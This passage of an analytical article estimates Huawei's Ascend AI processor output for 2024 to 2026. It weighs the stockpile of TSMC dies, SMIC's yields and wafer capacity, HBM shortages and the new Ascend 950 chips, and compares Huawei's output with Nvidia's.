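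Lutnick was vague about which chips his figure covered. Wccftech's *US Commerce Secretary Says China Is Far Behind In The Chip Race* describes it as covering advanced chips of the kind that train AI or run smartphones. It can't have included phone chips, because SMIC could have made more than 200,000 good dies in a month even if they had all been as large as Ascend dies. At Kessler's hearing, Representative Bill Huizenga asked whether the number meant Huawei's AI chips or all Chinese AI chips. According to Zafar's *China's Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most*, Kessler replied that Huawei's Ascend "production capacity" for 2025 would be "at or below 200,000".

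The officials were probably counting only what Huawei could make with Chinese dies, while the analysts counted everything it shipped. A stock of dies from Taiwan isn't production capacity, and Moolenaar's August letter, also from the House Select Committee on the CCP, described the number as what Huawei could "indigenously manufacture". Epoch AI also suspected that the estimate covered only processors from an entirely Chinese supply chain, but Huawei still relied on foreign memory in 2025, so a count of processors with Chinese logic dies is more plausible. However, neither official is on record as excluding the TSMC dies, and Kessler also said that Huawei would deliver most or all of the chips within China, as if he were describing its whole output.

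The narrower count also fits what CSIS had heard about SMIC. To make 200,000 910Cs in a year at a 75 per cent packaging yield, Huawei would need about 533,000 good dies. At 16 good dies per wafer, that would take about 2,800 wafers a month, or 14 per cent of SMIC's 7 nm output in early 2025. The same number of 910Bs would take about 5 per cent, before packaging losses. If SMIC supplied the dies for 200,000 of the 805,000 Ascends that Patel and colleagues expected, TSMC supplied the dies for the other three quarters.

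This resolves only part of the disagreement, because Patel and colleagues disputed SMIC's capacity as well as Huawei's total shipments. They called the 200,000 figure "significantly off the mark" because they thought SMIC could exceed it by allocating only a few more wafers.

### Whether the stockpile could have covered all the output

If Huawei needed more dies than TSMC had supplied, SMIC must have made the rest. The SemiAnalysis output figures are a good test because they are among the highest. Epoch AI breaks down the 2024 figure into 450,000 910Bs and about 50,000 910Cs. Subtracting the 910Cs from the 2025 total leaves 152,000 910Bs. The next table shows how many dies these processors would have needed, in millions. The 75 per cent packaging yield is for the 910C. The 910B's yield is unknown, so the last column applies the same rate to both.

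| | No packaging losses | 75% yield for the 910C only | 75% yield for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| 2025 | 1.46 | 1.89 | 1.94 |
| Both years | 2.01 | 2.48 | 2.68 |

A stockpile of 2.9 million dies could have covered everything Huawei shipped in both years, with 200,000 to 400,000 left over, but a stockpile of 2 million would have fallen short by roughly 500,000 to 700,000, and SMIC would have had to make the rest. With Bernstein's lower output estimates, Huawei would have needed 1.7 million to 2 million dies, so even the smaller stockpile could have been enough.

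The real margin may be smaller. Patel and colleagues treat all 2.9 million dies as usable, but if the count includes defective ones, a loss of 15 per cent would be enough to leave Huawei short. Huawei also sold some 910Bs in 2023, and any TSMC dies in those could not be used in later products.

High Ascend sales in 2024 and 2025 are therefore weak evidence of Chinese manufacturing capacity, because Huawei could have achieved them with few or no Chinese dies. But Huawei may also have used SMIC's dies as they arrived and kept some of TSMC's for later, and Patel and colleagues say their shipment figures include dies from both foundries. Finding an SMIC die in a single 910C would disprove the claim that TSMC made all the dies.

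## Production as the stockpile ran down

In September 2025 Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to use up its TSMC dies by about mid-2026. Ascend output should have fallen as the dies ran out if the stockpile had been concealing weak production in China, but held steady or grown if SMIC had caught up.

In 2026 Huawei also released the Ascend 950, which uses different logic dies from the 910B. Huawei can't have built 950s from the stockpile, so they are better evidence of Chinese production than the processors it sold in 2024 and 2025. But HBM was running short, which could limit output no matter how many logic dies SMIC made.

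### The HBM stockpile

Each 910C needs eight stacks of HBM, and the stacks TechInsights examined came from South Korea. The United States announced controls on HBM on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by 31 December. Patel and colleagues estimate that China bought 13 million stacks in all, including 11.4 million directly from Samsung, which sold 7 million of those in December.

Thirteen million stacks would be enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs, at eight stacks each. This is an upper limit, because it leaves out packaging losses and other Chinese buyers. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei received 80 per cent of the stacks and that 80 per cent of its packages work, which would reduce the number to about 1.04 million.

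Epoch AI also estimated how much memory Huawei had left at the start of 2026. At 16 GB per stack, Huawei's share came to about 166 million GB. Its production in late 2024 and 2025 would have used about 122 million GB, including memory lost in failed packages. The remaining roughly 45 million GB would be enough for 280,000 more 910Cs.

### Why SemiAnalysis forecast a fall

SemiAnalysis expected China to run out of foreign HBM by the end of 2025. Huawei would then depend on CXMT, China's largest memory manufacturer, which had shipped very little HBM. SemiAnalysis thought CXMT could make about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. Without more foreign HBM, Huawei's output would fall by about two thirds from the 805,000 Ascends SemiAnalysis expected in 2025.

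SemiAnalysis expected the supply of HBM, rather than SMIC's capacity, to limit Ascend production. It estimated that with enough HBM, Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026. That would take over 10 million good dies, or about 35,000 wafers a month at a 30 per cent yield, even before packaging losses. SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC would have 60,000 wafers a month of advanced capacity in 2026, so Ascends would have used more than half of it. The forecast was optimistic about SMIC, but it also implied that a fall in Ascend output would not necessarily show that SMIC was failing, since a shortage of HBM could also cause one.

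### Epoch AI's estimate for 2026

Output seems to have risen even as the stockpile of TSMC dies ran down. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. It calculated this figure from the number of processors each source of memory could support.

| Processor | Memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Lower-bandwidth memory, not HBM | 750,000 |
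| 910C | Stockpiled or smuggled HBM | 430,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

The 910C figure is 150,000 higher than the stockpile alone would allow at the start of the year. Epoch AI assumes that HBM smuggled in 2025 went into that year's 910Cs, which left more of the stockpile for 2026.

Counting only processors with Chinese HBM, Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 is close to the SemiAnalysis forecast. This agreement is weak confirmation because Epoch AI used SemiAnalysis's estimates of CXMT's HBM capacity. Almost all of the difference between their totals comes from other memory: the remaining stockpile, smuggled HBM, and most of all the slower memory in the 950PR.

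These figures come from a model, not a count of finished processors. The number of 950PRs comes from a press report of Huawei's plans, and Epoch AI calls its smuggling estimate "highly speculative". The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, the same as Epoch AI's total. But half of Epoch AI's total is also based on Huawei's plans, so the two figures are not fully independent.

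Huawei's expected revenue suggests that 1.5 million processors may be too high. Tom's Hardware reports that the company expected $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, or $8,000 per processor if it sold 1.5 million. According to Huxiu's *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026), an article on the Ascend shortage, the 950PR cost about 60,000 yuan (roughly $8,500) at the start of the year, and its price later rose above 80,000 yuan. Epoch AI assumes about $20,000 for a 950DT. At these prices, Huawei would reach $12 billion by selling fewer than 1.5 million processors, although large customers may have paid less.

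Huxiu also reports that Huawei said in September 2026 it had deployed more than 1,000 910C "SuperPods", its name for large groups of linked processors. If each has 384 processors, like the CloudMatrix 384, they contain at least 384,000 910Cs. That would be a minimum for Huawei's total 910C production, since it may also have sold some in smaller systems.

### What the slower memory cost

The 950PR and 950DT have the same logic dies but different memory. Huawei specifies 128 GB of memory and a bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes per second (TB/s) for the 950PR. The 910C has the same capacity and twice the bandwidth, and the 950DT reaches 4 TB/s. The 950PR may fall short of its specification, since TrendForce cites a report that it has 112 GB, and that the accelerator card built on it reaches 1.4 TB/s.

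TrendForce describes the 950PR's memory as HBM that Huawei developed itself. Epoch AI thinks it is closer to LPDDR, a cheaper type that CXMT was already making in large quantities. A purported photograph of the processor shows the memory modules too far from the logic dies to be HBM. Either way, the memory's published bandwidth is well below that of the 910C.

In 2025, Patel and colleagues had judged slower memory unsuitable for leading language models and large-scale use. Huawei reduced the effect of the slower memory by giving the two versions different jobs. When a language model answers a question, it first processes the whole prompt, a stage called prefill that mostly needs arithmetic. It then produces the answer piece by piece, a stage called decode that requires repeatedly reading its stored parameters from memory. Huawei designed the 950PR for prefill and kept the scarce HBM for the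 950DT, which is better at decode.

The slower memory therefore did more to maintain the number of processors made than their usefulness. In Epoch AI's mix of Ascend chips, the average chip made in 2026 has a memory bandwidth of about 2.6 TB/s, a fifth less than a 910C.

### Smaller dies and SMIC's yield

CSIS's source put SMIC's yield at 20 per cent for the 910C's 665 mm² dies. With the same density of random defects, SMIC's yield would be about 38 per cent (0.20^(400/665)) for the 950's two dies, which are about 400 mm² each.

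More of the smaller dies also fit on a wafer, about 140 instead of 80. SMIC would get about 53 good dies per wafer instead of 16, enough for 26 of the 950s instead of 8 of the 910Cs before packaging losses. Epoch AI's figures imply that a 950 has a little under two thirds of a 910C's processing power, so each wafer would still provide about twice as much computing power.

This gain supports Epoch AI's explanation for the smaller dies and suggests that Huawei expected defects to keep hurting SMIC's yields. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) describes the same approach, smaller dies with advanced packaging, as a way for Chinese companies to get reasonable yields and large volumes. Huawei would have gained less from this approach if SMIC had already been making 665 mm² dies at a high yield.

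SMIC could have supplied the logic dies for the 950 without improving its yields. Epoch AI's figure of 1.07 million 950s amounts to 2.14 million logic dies, and Huawei would need about 2.7 million if 80 per cent survived packaging. At 53 good dies per wafer, SMIC could make them with about 4,200 wafers a month, or 21 per cent of its 7 nm output in early 2025. High output of the 950 would therefore show that China could make AI processors in volume, but not that SMIC had reduced its defects.

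The calculation assumes that the 950's process has the same defect density as the one CSIS's source described. A newer process could have a higher defect density at first.

### The 950's foundry and the N+3 process

No public teardown appears to have identified the foundry that makes the 950. Epoch AI infers that SMIC makes it on its N+3 process, the successor to N+2, which observers had linked to the 910B. The alternative would be a new secret supply from TSMC, but the only support for that is an unverified rumour that SemiAnalysis reported in 2025.

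N+3 itself is better documented because Huawei uses it in a phone processor, the Kirin 9030. A SemiAnalysis teardown, *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026), found 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre, compared with 107.7 million for TSMC's N6, an improved 7 nm-class process. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* also identifies the Kirin's process as N+3 and describes it as significantly less scaled down than TSMC's and Samsung's 5 nm processes.

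SMIC reached this density without extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which TSMC uses to print its finest patterns. SMIC must instead use older machines that form the finest layers in several steps, which raises costs and makes errors more likely. Ahmad and Wagner conclude that N+3 matches N6 in density but not in maturity or cost.

The phone processor is weak evidence of how well SMIC can make Ascend dies, because it is only about 140 mm². Even at the defect density implied by the 20 per cent Ascend yield, about 71 per cent of the phone dies would be free of defects.

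Ahmad and Wagner also report that SMIC is licensing N+2 and N+3 to another Chinese foundry, Hua Hong, at the government's direction. A teardown of a 950 might therefore identify the process without showing which Chinese foundry used it, though it could still rule out TSMC.

SMIC probably started making the 950's dies well before the TSMC stockpile ran out. Tom's Hardware cites a JP Morgan estimate that SMIC's wafers take about eight months to become finished Ascends, compared with about three months for similar processes at TSMC. Epoch AI says the 950PR was in mass production in the first quarter of 2026. If Huawei was finishing processors by March, SMIC must have started the wafers by about July 2025.

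### Whether TSMC's dies could still supply the 910C

Huawei may have made some or all of its 2026 910Cs with TSMC dies. Epoch AI's estimates for 2024 to 2026 add up to 600,000 910Bs and 1.08 million 910Cs, which contain 2.76 million logic dies. That is slightly below the 2.9 million dies that SemiAnalysis estimates were in the stockpile.

Packaging losses could have left Huawei short of dies. If 80 per cent of 910Cs survived assembly and Huawei lost no 910Bs, it would have needed 3.3 million dies, 400,000 more than it had received. At 16 good dies per wafer, SMIC could have made the missing dies from 25,000 wafers, a little over one month of its 7 nm output in early 2025. If the stockpile was only 2 million dies, the shortfall would have been 1.3 million, or about four months of output.

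Epoch AI's estimate of 910C output in 2026 assumes that Huawei had a logic die for every available set of memory stacks. If Huawei ran out of dies, it may have made fewer 910Cs, so the estimate can't prove that SMIC filled the gap.

### The comparison with Nvidia

Analysts often measure output in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of an Nvidia H100, a processor first shipped in 2022. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 1.5 million Ascends in 2026 will be equivalent to 880,000 H100s. It expects Nvidia to produce 5.9 million processors, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei's total would be just under 4 per cent of Nvidia's, or 6 per cent at the top of Epoch AI's uncertainty range.

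The number of processors also overstates Huawei's growth, because a 950 has less processing power than a 910C. The number rose by almost 90 per cent from 2025 to 2026, but Huawei's total computing power rose by about 60 per cent, if a 910B counts as half a 910C.

McGuire reached a similar share at the end of 2025 with simpler assumptions. He assumed that Nvidia would make 6.75 million processors in 2026 and Huawei 1 million, or 2 million in a deliberately generous case. Huawei's output came to less than 3 per cent of Nvidia's in the first case. For the second, McGuire gives 4 per cent in one part of his article and about 5 per cent in another. He was arguing against selling Nvidia's H200 to China, but Huawei is far behind even in his generous case, which assumes half a million more Huawei processors than Epoch AI estimates.

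Huawei compares better with Nvidia on processor count and memory bandwidth. It makes about a quarter as many processors. Counting only Ascends with Chinese HBM, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei has about 0.5 per cent of Nvidia's computing power but 1.4 per cent of its bandwidth. Adding the rest of the 2026 output, at the bandwidths given above, raises the bandwidth share to roughly 6 per cent.

Huawei's case for competing with Nvidia rests mainly on linking many processors into large systems. The successor to the CloudMatrix 384 is due to link 8,192 processors, while Nvidia's comparable system links 72. Morgan Stanley analyst Charlie Chan argues in The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) that better system design is narrowing "the effective gap".

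Linking weaker processors into large systems can make them more useful, especially for models whose parts can run on many processors at once. But Epoch AI says that the 8,192-processor system cannot give every pair of processors a full-speed connection, and that Huawei has not published the measurements needed to judge the system. Huawei's software is also less mature than Nvidia's. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek could not complete a training run on Ascend processors even with help from Huawei's engineers. Linking processors also doesn't increase the number of dies that Chinese factories make.

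### Shortages in late 2026

Demand in China was still well ahead of supply in the second half of 2026. The 910C had sold out there by late August, according to *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (Liang, 2026). *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reports that in September Huawei put off selling its AI processors worldwide because it could not meet demand at home. Huxiu quotes one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, Eric Xu, urging suppliers to work faster and produce more.

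DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times. That is half of the 950DTs in Epoch AI's estimate for 2026. The newspaper also reports that Huawei raised the 950DT's price by 60 per cent and told customers that components were scarce.

Memory was one of the scarce components. In November, *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) relayed a report by The Information that Chinese manufacturers could not make enough HBM and that Huawei had asked some customers to find their own. Huawei would have little reason for this request unless it expected to have logic dies waiting for memory, which fits SemiAnalysis's view that HBM had become the tighter limit.

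But logic dies were still in short supply. Huxiu reports that Richard Yu, a senior Huawei executive, said China's advanced chip capacity could not meet demand for both phones and AI processors. SMIC may have been able to make enough dies for the Ascends that Huawei had memory for, but that would have left less capacity for other chips.
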